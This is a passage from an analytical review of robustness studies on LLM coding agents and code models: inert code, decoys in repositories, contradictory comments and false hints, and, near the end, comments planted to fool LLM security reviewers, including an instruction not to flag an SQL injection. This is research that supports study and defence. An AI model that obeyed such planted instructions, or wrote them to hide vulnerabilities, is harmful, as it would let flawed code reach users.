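There are at least two possible explanations. The insertions may interact, since an agent can learn to recognise and skip one kind of inert code more easily than four kinds mixed and nested inside each other. Or the number of insertions may matter less than whether there are any, so that a few inserted loops are almost as troublesome as many. A version with a quarter of the loops and no other insertions would help to decide between these explanations, but Evolve-CTF did not include one.

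Renaming is a clearer example of an interaction. Alone, it lowered the rate by 0.7 points, but it lowered the rate for loops from 88.5% to 81.2%, for functions from 94.3% to 89.4%, and for the two combined from 64.0% to 55.7%. In a file full of random names, the original program's sensible names probably help a reader find the working code, and renaming removes that contrast. Testing each transformation only in isolation would have missed this. However, no programmer would write the inserted code, so the numbers do not carry over to composed refactorings.

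### How the runs failed

Of the failed runs, 97.9% reached the token limit. Only 1.1% ended with three wrong flags and 1% at the message limit.

Models made 8,776 tool calls on the combined versions, compared with 4,440 on the clean versions. Most of the extra calls were searches. Uses of `grep`, which finds lines containing a given piece of text, rose from at most 26 to 1,786, and uses of `sed`, which can print a chosen range of lines, rose from 124 to 943. The use of `cat`, which prints a whole file, stayed almost the same.

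DeepSeek V3.2 used this approach on a renamed and combined version of Primary Knowledge, the other *Cybench* challenge. It searched for standard functions that convert text to numbers, whose names the renaming had not changed because they belong to an outside library. That led it to line 119, where the program prepares the flag for encryption. It then printed about ten lines around it and solved the challenge.

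Averaged over the 13 configurations, a run took about 4.5 tool calls on a clean version. Loops added 2.2 calls, functions 1.1, conditionals 0.9 and comments 0.3. Combining them added 4.8, close to the sum of 4.5, but the solve rate fell by twice as much as expected. A budget limit could produce this pattern. Suppose a challenge normally takes 120,000 tokens and two insertions each add 60,000. A run could stay within the budget with either insertion but exceed it with both and fail.

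Honarvar and colleagues go further than their evidence when they infer from the failures that the rewriting does not usually cause errors of logic. Flags tend to have a recognisable format, so an agent that has misunderstood the code can often see that it has no flag to submit, and it will keep trying until it runs out of tokens. Token-limit failures therefore include agents that were hopelessly lost as well as agents that were nearly finished.

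In two of DeepSeek V3.2's attempts at the obfuscated version of Primary Knowledge, a small difference separated success from failure. The challenge uses RSA, an encryption method that normally relies on a number *n* that is the product of two large primes. The program multiplies 2⁰ primes, or just one, so *n* is itself prime and the message is easy to decrypt. In the successful attempt, the model decompressed the code, tried for a while to decode it, and then solved the problem mainly from the numbers in the output file.

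In the failed attempt, the model left a quotation mark unclosed in its decompression command. It then tried to run the program instead, found that a library was missing, and spent tokens trying to install it. It eventually decompressed the code correctly and had just established that *n* was not the product of two primes when it reached its token limit. With more tokens, it would probably have found the flag.

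### Understanding or effort

A perturbation that only makes a challenge slower to solve should matter less as the budget grows, while one that defeats the model's understanding should continue to matter. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use a measure that could help to separate the two. For a set of runs, it gives the share that succeed within *t* tokens:

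*S*(*t*) = (runs solved within *t* tokens) / (all runs)

If a rewrite only adds work, the variant's solve rate, plotted against tokens, should rise later than the clean version's but reach the same height. If the model cannot understand the variant, its curve should level off lower. The Evolve-CTF solve rates give only one point on each curve, at 200,000 tokens, which is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

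The curves would probably keep rising with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report results for ten models on 71 of AISI's own CTFs with up to 50 million tokens per run, 250 times the Evolve-CTF limit. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, including Claude Opus 4.5, which is also in the Evolve-CTF experiment. Many of AISI's challenges are much harder than Evolve-CTF's, so these results don't show how many tokens the rewritten puzzles would need.

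As a rough guide, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, though with a lot of variation. On that scale, 200,000 tokens is enough for a task that takes a person several minutes. That is easily enough to change one line of a short, readable program, but it might not be enough to find the same line among nested loops and functions with random names.

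Cost was the main reason for the low limit. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each. At that price, repeating all 24,960 runs would cost around $250,000. Raising the limit only for the clean and combined versions of a few challenges would be a cheaper test.

Honarvar and colleagues argue that a larger budget would not change their finding that composition and obfuscation demand more effort. This is true, and effort is worth measuring in its own right. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) found that agents facing planted false evidence typically took 20 more turns even when they recovered the flag. But a larger budget could change the size of the drop from 98.0% to 64.0%, the result readers are most likely to take as a measure of understanding.

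Newer models would probably lose less performance under the same token limit, even if they were no better at reading perturbed code. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models needed fewer output tokens for the CTFs they could solve, so newer models can do more with 200,000 tokens than models could in 2025. Models have also become more capable. AISI reported near-100% success for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its set of narrow cyber challenges, within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks were not perturbed, and the Evolve-CTF experiment included neither model.

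## Decoys planted in software repositories

The code that Honarvar and colleagues inserted was mostly unrelated to the puzzle. In results from August 2026, Mahmud and colleagues also planted decoys, which repeat words from the task. They mixed the decoys with a dozen other rewrites and tested agents on real bug reports in full software repositories. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and in 10 of the 16 settings the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

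### Two decoys that answer a search

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two collections of problems from real projects. Each task gives the agent a repository (a project's complete set of files) and an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature). The agent succeeds if its edits to the code make a set of failing tests pass without breaking a second set that already passes. Each task also has a reference fix, which shows the files that need to change.

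Agents usually look for the right file by searching for words from the issue, and these searches return a lot of irrelevant code even without decoys. In an example from *Extracting Conceptual Knowledge to Locate Software Issues* (2025), searching the Expensify app's repository for "leave", "member" and "group" matched 19, 137 and 139 functions.

Mahmud and colleagues first ask the model under test to list the method names and text strings that the issue mentions. One transformation then assigns such a string to a variable that the program never reads, and the other adds a method with such a name whose body never runs. If an issue mentioned the message "coupon expired" and a method called `apply_discount`, the decoys might look like this:

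```python
def checkout(cart):
    note = "coupon expired"
    return cart.total()

class Invoice:
    def apply_discount(self, *args, **kwargs):
        if False:
            ...
```

Their catalogue of 14 transformations also includes plain inert code, such as a dummy assignment under `if False`. This makes a file longer, so it mainly affects an agent that has already opened the file, while a decoy can also bring an agent to a file it had no reason to open. Another transformation splits a string in two, as in `"coupon " + "expired"`, so a search for the whole message misses the real code.

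A decoy probably matters most when the search term is rare. Ten extra matches make little difference to a search that already returns 139, but they could make it hard to find a method that the project defines only once.

### Variants drawn from a distribution

There are a huge number of ways to apply 14 transformations to a repository, and a researcher could make an agent look robust or fragile by choosing among them. Mahmud and colleagues therefore wrote a small programming language, VDL, for stating how the choice is made. A VDL program makes random choices as it rewrites a repository, so it defines a probability distribution over variants. The program in their experiments works like this:

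1. Choose three of the 14 transformations at random.
2. For each one, draw a number *p* between 0 and 1. Include every file that the reference fix changes, and include each other source file with probability *p*.
3. In each included file, rewrite 70% of the places where the transformation could apply.
4. For a decoy, repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to five terms from the issue, with the same *p* and a limit of about ten files per term.

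The measured drop is an average over the variants this program can produce. The program gets no feedback from the agent, so someone who searched for the most harmful variants could cause a larger drop.

The random choice also limits what the experiment can show about decoys. Only two of the 14 transformations plant them, so the chance that a variant includes neither is

(12/14) × (11/13) × (10/12) ≈ 60%.

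At most about 40% of the variants contain a decoy, and those variants also contain other changes, so the overall results of Mahmud and colleagues do not show how much harm the decoys did. The researchers describe one program that would apply a single transformation at a time and another that would flood the relevant files with decoys, but they have not run either.

### Does every variant pose the same task?

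Mahmud and colleagues prove that any variant a valid VDL program can produce has the same files and tests as the original repository, and that its code behaves the same on every input. Each transformation changes only the contents of source files and preserves behaviour, so any sequence of them does too. Checking thousands of edits therefore reduces to checking 14 rules. But the proof depends on the rules being safe, and the evidence for that comes from tests.

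The proposition also applies only to the repository as the agent receives it. Suppose an issue asks for a new method, and a decoy with the same name sits at the end of the class. When a Python class defines a method twice, the later definition replaces the earlier one. If the agent wrote a correct method above the decoy, calls to it would run the decoy instead and return nothing. The decoy rule skips a class that already has a method of that name, but this class has none until the agent adds it. An agent that tested its work would probably notice the problem, but the problem would not have arisen in the original repository.

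### Hazards that a single function does not have

Most earlier studies rewrote short functions, where everything that affects a line of code is in view. In a repository, the relevant code may be in another file. Mahmud and colleagues describe three kinds of hazard.

The first is shadowed names. One transformation rewrites a `for` loop using Python's built-in function `next`. If the project defines its own `next` function, the rewritten loop may call that instead.

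Unknown types are another hazard. Swapping the two sides of `a + b` can change the result if they are text, and Python also lets programmers define `+` for their own types, possibly in a distant file. The tool swaps the sides only if it can determine both types and confirm that the order does not matter.

Reflection, a program's ability to inspect its own structure, is the strangest of the three, because it means that even code that does nothing can change the result. For example, Python's `locals()` returns all the variables in the current function:

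```python
def summary():
    total = 3
    return locals()
```

This function returns one variable, but adding an unused string variable above the last line would make it return two. The decoy rule therefore skips any function that inspects its variables in this way, and the rule for dead methods skips classes whose framework controls what they may contain.

Such cases are rare, but a single variant can involve thousands of edits, so a rule that mishandles them will probably encounter one. The rules therefore skip any edit that cannot be shown to be safe. Drăgoi (2026), in *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, took similar care when renaming about 900 identifiers per task in Java repositories. The tool left alone some classes that outside frameworks manage, as well as public methods that nothing in the project calls, since other software might call them.

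Mahmud and colleagues checked their transformation rules on three projects with about 43,000 tests in total: SymPy (12,994), sqlfluff (10,060) and xarray (19,917). They applied each rule separately, wherever it applied, and every test gave the same result as before. They also ran each task's own tests on every variant and discarded any variant that changed the outcome.

This is much stronger evidence than a check by eye, and Hort et al. showed how often published rules fail. But tests cover only some of a program's behaviour and are most likely to miss rare hazards. The checks also confirm only that the bug is still there and the rest still works. They do not include applying a known fix to the variant to see whether it passes, a step Honarvar and colleagues took with their reference solutions.

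### The degradation formula

Let *p*(*C*) be the probability that an agent resolves a task when it starts from repository *C*. For a VDL program *g*, let *μ*(*g*) be the average of *p*(*C*) over the variants that *g* produces. The degradation is

Δ(*g*) = *p*(original) − *μ*(*g*).

If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs on the original and 16 of 20 on the variants, the estimated degradation is 10 percentage points (90% − 80%). A negative value means the agent did better on the variants.

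Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants. One run per variant may seem too few, given how much agents vary, but it is the best use of a fixed budget for estimating an average. Suppose there are *N* variants with *K* runs each, or *R* = *NK* runs in total. If *σ*² measures how much difficulty differs between variants, and *ν* measures the agent's randomness on a given variant, the variance of the estimate is

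*σ*²/*N* + *ν*/(*NK*) = (*Kσ*² + *ν*)/*R*.

For a fixed *R*, this is smallest when *K* = 1. But a single failure could then come from a hard variant or from the agent's bad luck, so researchers cannot tell which variants cause trouble.

### Results for two scaffolds and four models

The experiment used 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. The four models were Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model ran in two scaffolds: mini-SWE agent, which provides only a command line, and OpenCode, which adds tools for searching and editing and can hand work to subagents. There were 17,280 runs across the 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

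The resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and in six of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If the rewriting had no effect, fewer than one of the 16 would be expected to show a significant drop, so the effect is real in at least some configurations. These are the averages over the four models:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Resolved on original | Average drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
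| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 89.05% | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.65 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 76.35% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 |

No model was consistently the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, but 5.2 in OpenCode, the most. Opus in mini-SWE agent lost 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6.7 on SWE-bench Pro, the largest drop in the study, but in OpenCode it lost less on SWE-bench Pro than any other model. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the model, scaffold and codebase together.

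Some of this reshuffling is probably noise, because most of the drops are small compared with their uncertainty, and a ranking of four nearly equal numbers will often change when someone repeats the experiment. A robustness ranking from one scaffold therefore may not hold in another. The ranking by resolve rate was much more stable, staying the same after the rewriting in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark.

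Three tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop for Opus. They fell by nearly 40 points each on average, while the other 23 fell by about 2.5. But with 20 runs in each condition, a single task has to change by roughly 25 points to stand out from chance. Only 14 of the 432 pairs of task and agent changed that much, and chance alone could produce up to about 22, so the data do not establish that any particular task is fragile. One task improved by 55 points for MiniMax in OpenCode.

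Token costs rose more consistently than the failure rate. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, they rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0%, while the number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. The increase came mostly from higher token costs per step, probably because the files were longer and agents read more of them. Opus in mini-SWE agent was an exception. It took about 20% fewer steps on SWE-bench Verified but wrote more at each one, so its token costs still rose slightly.

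Smaller experiments can easily miss effects of this size. Drăgoi ran Claude Code and Codex on 25 Java tasks with renamed identifiers and, in some variants, restructured code. Neither agent's success rate fell, but identical runs often differed by more than the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

### Repositories the models already know

Public repositories are also in the models' training data, which makes the results harder to interpret. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, gave models the issue descriptions from SWE-bench Verified piece by piece, without access to the code. Human judges found clear signs that each model remembered something specific about more than 65% of the tasks.

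They then disguised the repositories, mainly by consistently replacing the project's own names, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Together, all their changes lowered the resolve rate by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. For the three models they tested with each change separately, the new names alone lowered it by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than any other change. In one task from the Django web framework, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

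GPT-5.4-mini resolved 19 of 110 tasks created after its release (17.27%), both with and without the disguise. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks harder. The result is suggestive, but the model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide.

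Decoys may mislead an agent less if it remembers the repository. Mahmud and colleagues left file names, class names and most other names unchanged, so an agent that remembers which file the fix belongs in may go straight to it and never come across the decoys. If so, the same decoys would do more harm in a private repository that the model had never seen.

### Agents that noticed

Mahmud and colleagues closely read 20 runs, most of them chosen because something unusual had happened. In one, Opus searched the Openlibrary repository for a term from the issue and was misled by several unread strings that contained it, which is direct evidence that a decoy can work as intended. Two of the three tasks behind Opus's 6.7-point drop are also from Openlibrary, so decoys may have contributed to the drop, but one run is not enough to tell.

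Other agents recognised that something was wrong with the code. Opus tidied up some of the rewritten code in another project while fixing the bug, which made its edit larger and riskier. MiniMax saw in the project's history that the latest commit had added the strange code, and restored the earlier version before making its final changes. Kimi noticed a split string near a failing test, wrongly blamed the string for the failure, and submitted an incorrect fix. In another case, Opus read rewritten code several times and never mentioned it.

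An agent that restores the earlier version is working on the original code, which defeats the experiment. Agents often did this when the researchers planted decoys without limits, so the researchers allow at most five terms per decoy transformation and about ten files per term. A transformation can still affect up to 50 files besides those in the reference fix.

Because of the limit, the results apply to decoys sparse enough that agents usually leave them alone. They are weak evidence about a repository full of decoys. Some agents still restored the original code, which would tend to make the measured drop smaller. It is also debatable whether restoring the code is a failure. A programmer who found a commit full of meaningless code might well do the same, and the result passes the tests if the bug is fixed.

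### Decoys that look like vulnerabilities

A decoy can also imitate a security flaw. Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt (2018) proposed such decoys in *Chaff Bugs* as a defence against human attackers and automated tools. They added thousands of bugs to real programs, including the nginx web server, and built each one so that nobody could exploit it. The tools that analysts then used to sort crashes classified the bugs as exploitable, so an attacker would waste time on them.

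Gülay's 2025 master's thesis at Sabancı University, *Mitigating Vulnerability Leakage from LLMs for Secure Code Analysis*, applied the idea to language models. Gülay wanted to let developers get help with their code without revealing its weaknesses to the company that runs the model, but acknowledges that the same method could hide malicious flaws from an audit. The dataset has 300 C and 100 Python snippets, each with at least one known vulnerability. A language model added further vulnerabilities to each snippet, along with obfuscation and other changes meant to mislead.

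The share of snippets in which a model named a type of flaw found in the original code fell from 63.6% to 2.7% for GPT-4o-mini, from 66.8% to 14.9% for GPT-4o and from 67.8% to 20.5% for Llama 4 Scout. All three models are now old. These drops are many times larger than those in the repository experiment, but Gülay tested the decoys only in combination with other misleading changes. In the thesis, Gülay reports that a person checked the rewritten code but does not report running it, so the rewriting may have removed some of the original flaws. The same could have happened in Li and colleagues' study.

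### What counts as a correct answer

The thesis describes its decoys in two incompatible ways. In one place they are unreachable, harmless or benign, and in another they are "real, functioning vulnerabilities". A functioning vulnerability is not a decoy in the sense of inert code, because it changes what the program does on some inputs. The distinction also determines which answers are right. The prompt told the models to list only issues that were actually in the code, and Gülay counted an answer as correct if it included an original flaw, whatever else it listed. For a snippet with one original flaw and one decoy, the possible answers are:

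| The model reports | Gülay's score | If the decoy is harmless | If the decoy is a real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original flaw | Correct | Correct | Incomplete |
| Only the decoy | Wrong | Wrong, with a false alarm | Incomplete |
| Both | Correct | Correct, with a false alarm | Correct |
| Neither | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

If the decoys are real flaws, a model that reports only the decoy has found one of two vulnerabilities but gets no credit for it. The low scores would then show that models left flaws out of their lists. That is a serious weakness in an audit, but it is different from being fooled by harmless code. Running a proof-of-concept input for each flaw would show whether the decoys are real flaws or harmless code.

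The repository experiment avoids this problem because it scores agents by running tests. An agent will fail them if it edits only a dead method, but can pass if it ignores that method. A benchmark in which models list vulnerabilities has no such tests, so its builders need to label the decoys as well as the flaws.

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tests security scanners on 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications, with 676 labelled vulnerabilities and 120 "false-positive traps", which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. In one trap, a login function passes a user's input to a database query, which looks open to attack, but the database library handles the input safely. If a scanner flags a trap, the benchmark counts a false alarm. If a report could match either a trap or a real flaw nearby, the scanner gets credit for the flaw. Pellew and Raza sell the scanner that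 ranks first on their main measure, and they disclose this.

That measure, F3, gives recall nine times the weight of precision, so the traps hardly affect it. A scanner that found all 676 vulnerabilities and also flagged all 120 traps, with no other false alarms, would have a precision of 676/796, or 85%, and would score 98.3 out of 100. It would score 91.8 under F1, which weights precision and recall equally. The share of traps flagged is therefore needed as a separate figure to show whether decoys fool a scanner.

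## Comments that contradict the code

The comments that Honarvar and colleagues inserted were mostly random or unrelated to the program, and they barely affected the models. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested comments that contradict the code next to them. They gave 17 models short Python functions and asked what each function would return. False comments lowered the average score by 13.5 percentage points, about as much as disguising the code itself did. Models that reason before they answer usually lost much less, and by October 2025 the best of them lost almost nothing.

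### A question the code can settle

In output prediction, a model gets a function and an input and must predict the return value. Running the program gives the correct answer, so nobody has to label the samples by hand or use a second model to grade the replies. Even a misleading comment cannot change the return value, so a model that follows the code should give the same answer with or without it.

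The task also makes the variants easier to check, because each one needs to return the same value only for the one input in the question. Lam and colleagues ran every variant to confirm that it did.

A model can produce the correct output without tracing the program correctly, for example by making two errors that cancel out or by recognising a familiar function and guessing. Gao, Peng and colleagues point out in *CoRE* that existing benchmarks mainly check the final output and leave the intermediate steps untested.

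### What each variant isolates

CodeCrash has 1,279 questions. Of these, 800 come from CRUXEval and use short functions written by a language model. The other 479 come from LiveCodeBench and use solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, a programming practice site. The clean version of each function has a standard layout and no comments.

One LiveCodeBench function goes through a string and, wherever two neighbouring characters differ, adds the distance to the nearer end. For `'0011'` it returns 2. False text can go into such a function in three ways:

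```python
# contradictory comment
ans = 0  # The 'ans' variable is initialized but never populated.

# the same message as a print statement
print("The 'ans' variable is initialized but never populated.")
ans = 0

# false hint
return ans  # The return value is 3
```

GPT-4o wrote general false statements about loops, conditions, variables and so on, and the researchers filtered them by hand. They used these statements in both the contradictory comments and the print statements. For the hints, GPT-4o changed the correct answer to each question into a plausible wrong one.

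Lam and colleagues also changed the structure of the code. They replaced names with labels such as `Var_1`, rewrote conditions in roundabout but equivalent forms, and inserted inert code, including functions that would loop forever if anything called them. Another variant combined all three changes. The table shows the average change in score, in percentage points, when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

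| Variant | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | −2.4 | −8.2 | −4.6 |
| Rewritten conditions | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Inert code | −8.0 | −3.9 | −6.5 |
| All three structural changes | −13.2 | −15.5 | −14.0 |
| Contradictory comments | −12.0 | −16.0 | −13.5 |
| Print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 | −13.3 |
| False hint | −7.1 | −17.8 | −11.1 |

Renaming did more harm in LiveCodeBench than in CRUXEval because it removed more information. LiveCodeBench functions have informative names, such as `minimumCost`, whereas every CRUXEval function is already called `f`.

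The print statements test whether models give comments special weight. If models did, moving the messages out of comments should have reduced the harm, but the average drop was almost the same. DeepSeek-V3 lost 17.5 points with comments and 13.0 with print statements, while Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 10.5 and 16.7. The comparison is inexact because a print statement runs, which gives the model an extra step to follow. It also changes what the program displays, so this variant does not strictly preserve the program's semantics, although the return value stays the same.

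None of the seven variants adds true or neutral comments, so some of the 13.5-point drop could come from the extra text rather than because the comments are false. The hint is better evidence that the content matters, because it adds only one short comment yet lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on LiveCodeBench by 32.1 points. Counting the wrong answers that repeated the hint would show its influence more directly.

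These figures come from an earlier version of the paper. The published version reports an average drop of 23.2%, measured relative to the original score rather than in percentage points. A fall from 60% to 46% is 14 percentage points, or 23% of the original score. The earlier results for the combined structural changes and the three kinds of false text also average 23.2% when converted this way.

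### Step-by-step answers

Predicting the result of a loop without writing out the intermediate steps is hard, even when the code is clean. When Lam and colleagues asked the same 17 models to execute the program step by step, the average score on clean code rose from about 57% to 78%, and the average relative drop caused by perturbations fell to 13.8%.

The improvement was largest for the false hint, which now lowered scores by 4.6 points instead of 11.1. Contradictory comments still lowered scores by 11.0 points, and the drop for print statements grew slightly, from 13.3 to 14.6. Lam and colleagues found that models often copied the printed messages into their reasoning and then treated them as facts about the program.

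A model could also make ordinary mistakes while working through the code. In one function with all three structural changes, DeepSeek-V3 correctly identified several pieces of inert code, but then wrongly assumed that a working line belonged to one of the loops that never run, and left it out.

### Reasoning models and the false hint

Lam and colleagues tested three reasoning models separately, one of them at two settings. All scored above 93% on the clean versions of both sets. These are the results for LiveCodeBench, with changes in percentage points:

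| Model | Clean score | Comments | Print statements | False hint | Average tokens, clean | Average tokens, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 99.0% | −12.3 | −3.5 | −19.6 | 240 | 330 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 100.0% | −5.6 | −0.6 | −28.4 | 1,084 | 3,767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | −2.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 906 | 2,597 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.0% | −4.6 | −1.9 | −1.0 | 1,518 | 3,713 |

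Here, every model's performance fell more with misleading comments than with misleading print statements. Lam and colleagues attribute the difference to models still tending to treat comments as authoritative.

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B almost always rejected the hint, but they used two to three times as many tokens to do so, which a score alone would not show. More reasoning did not make o3-mini better at rejecting the hint. At the high reasoning setting, it answered every clean question correctly but lost 28.4 points when the hint was present, more than it lost at the low setting.

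On four of the 479 LiveCodeBench questions, QwQ-32B's reasoning exceeded 32,000 tokens. In one case that Lam and colleagues examined, the model quickly worked out the correct answer, −1, but then came to a comment that gave the answer as 12. It repeated the calculation several times, looked for a reading of the code that would produce 12, and began to invent explanations. The output ended with the word "Hmm" repeated more than 12,000 times.

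The researchers also counted words such as "wait" and "perhaps" in the reasoning. The running total grew with the square of the reasoning's length, so these words became steadily more frequent. Lam and colleagues call the outcome "Reasoning Collapse" and argue that it is not a low-level glitch. The rising count supports this view for the earlier stages, but thousands of repetitions of one word look more like a text generator stuck in a loop than continued reasoning. Such cases were rare, though the four runaway cases could account for most of the drop in QwQ-32B's score under the hint, which was equivalent to five questions.

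### When false comments helped

CodeCrash also tests the reverse task on the CRUXEval functions, in which a model is given the output and must find an input that could have produced it. When models answered immediately, the combined structural changes lowered the average score by 15.9 points and a false hint about the input lowered it by 12.6, but contradictory comments raised it by 2.2.

Lam and colleagues explain this by noting that many questions have more than one right answer. One CRUXEval function removes a plus sign from text. If the output is `abc`, the input could have been `a+bc` or `abc`. A model that relies on a comment saying the loop does nothing will answer `abc`, which is correct. The comment has led the model to the easiest valid input, so the higher score doesn't show that it understood the function better.

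### Later models

*TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, October 2025) repeated the main CodeCrash tests on 16 models, with new questions from the programming sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. Three of the four CodeCrash authors also worked on TREAT, so it is not an independent replication. The table shows some of the results as percentages of each model's clean score. The last two models listed answered without reasoning first.

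| Model | Clean score | Structural changes | Comments | Print statements | False hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | +0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | −1.0% | −0.5% | −0.5% | −1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.7% | −8.6% | −2.5% | −7.1% | −7.6% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% | −0.5% | −13.6% | −1.5% | −6.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.6% | −2.5% | −27.6% | −10.8% | −8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.8% | −12.8% | −30.5% | −27.4% | −20.7% |
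| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.6% | −21.2% | −31.1% | −27.2% | −33.8% |

The seven reasoning models lost 4.6% on average and the other nine lost 21.5%. Gao and colleagues report an average drop of 14.1% across all the models and conclude that all of them degrade substantially, but GPT-5 clearly does not. The paper's text also gives the average drop for misleading comments as 20.0%, but the individual results average 16.0%, slightly less than the 16.5% for print statements.

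The better results probably aren't due to easier questions, because older models did no better on the new set. With false comments, GPT-4o's score fell by about 20% in CodeCrash and 21% in TREAT, and DeepSeek-V3's fell by 26% and 31%. But reasoning didn't always prevent a large drop. Qwen3-235B's score fell by 27.6%, while that of the much smaller Qwen3-32B fell by 4.9%.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored too close to 100% for the test to separate them, and newer models have since replaced both. Harder programs might still reveal a difference, and so might counting the tokens each model uses to reject the false text. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) also used output prediction and found that the accuracy of the DeepSeek-R1 family stayed stable when the code was transformed or its inputs changed, though at only 38% to 67%. It reports a "stark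 divergence" between this family and GPT-5.2, so one reasoning model's robustness is a poor guide to another's.

### Is it reasonable to trust a comment?

Most comments are true, so a model that relies on them will usually be right. A test where every inserted comment is false may therefore seem to penalise the model unfairly.

Simple arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose a model can work out the return value from the code with probability *a*, and a comment stating that value is correct with probability *h*. The model is then right with probability *a* if it always follows the code, and *h* if it always follows the comment. When the 17 ordinary models answered immediately, *a* was about 0.57. If nine in ten such comments are true in everyday code, these models would do better there by always following the comment, but they would always be wrong in CodeCrash, where *h* is zero.

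For some tasks, a model is right to rely on the text. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem et al., 2025) tested small, older models such as GPT-J and CodeLlama on code completion. It separately altered characters, words or whole sentences in the code, the task description and the comments. Changes to words reduced performance more than changes to sentences. In 62% of the inputs, the model received only a description, the imports and the function's definition, with no partial code. It had nothing to check the description against, so a wrong answer to an altered input does not show that it relied on the text too much.

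Output prediction is different because the function is complete and the question is only what it returns. A comment may be useful evidence of what the programmer intended, which can matter in a security review, but it does not affect the return value. The objection is strongest for models that answer immediately, since they have little chance to work through the code. This fits the finding that a false hint did much less harm when models had that chance. But the objection does not justify o3-mini's errors, since at its high setting it could answer every clean LiveCodeBench question and its score still fell 28.4 points when the false hint was added.

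Lam and colleagues also told three models to ignore the comments. When the models answered immediately, this made almost no difference. GPT-4o scored 64.5% on the clean LiveCodeBench questions, 45.7% with contradictory comments, and 45.9% with the comments and the instruction. If the models had merely been trusting comments as a sensible default, the instruction should have removed most of the harm. The instruction worked better when the models reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-V3's score with contradictory comments rose from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below its clean score.

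## Comments that tell a reviewer the code is safe

In CodeCrash, false comments lowered many models' scores when they had to predict what a function returns. In a security review, someone might write false comments to get a vulnerability past the reviewer. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested eight models on 100 vulnerable samples and found that such comments made almost no difference on average. Schefold (2026), in *The Deception Delta*, found a large drop on smart contracts built to deceive. Some models described the harmful mechanism correctly, then dismissed it as harmless. The main difference between the two experiments is that Thornton's models could check the claims against readable code.

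### Eight versions of each sample

Thornton wrote 50 samples in Python, 30 in JavaScript and 20 in Java, most of them 15 to 60 lines long and each with one vulnerability. Conventional static analysis tools, which look for flaws without running the program, could detect every one. The versions of a sample differ only in their comments:

| Version | Comments | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | None | 100 |
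| Accurate | True descriptions, with explicit warnings about the flaw | 100 |
| Neutral | General descriptions that leave out security | 100 |
| Misleading | False descriptions of the code | 100 |
| Adversarial | Claims of an earlier security review or of protection elsewhere | 100 |
| Authority spoofing | Detailed false records of a security review | 30 |
| Attention dilution | Long, accurate comments on harmless code and brief dismissals of the flaw | 30 |
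| Technical deception | False safety arguments that cite real standards | 30 |

Five of the models are commercial and three are open-weight. Thornton tested the open-weight models on only the bare and adversarial versions, and ran each combination once, in February 2026. Newer models have since replaced most of the eight.

A program counted an answer as a detection if it contained a keyword from the sample's list, such as the name of the flaw. But an adversarial comment can itself contain a keyword, and a model that merely repeats the comment then gets credit. Thornton argues that any bias cancels out because both versions of a sample use the same list, but the bare version has no comment to repeat. Thornton checked 14 answers to the last three versions in the table and found one that got credit for repeating the comment, but gives no separate figure for the main adversarial version.

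### False statements and instructions

Thornton's example of an adversarial comment states that someone has already reviewed and approved a database query, and ends with an instruction not to flag the query as SQL injection.

Statements and instructions in comments call for different defences. A model can resist a false statement by checking whether it is true, but it resists an instruction by recognising that it shouldn't take orders from the code it is reviewing. Developers now train models to rank their users' instructions above any they find in data, and Thornton suggests that this training helps explain the results. The experiment can't confirm that, because its adversarial comments mix statements with instructions.

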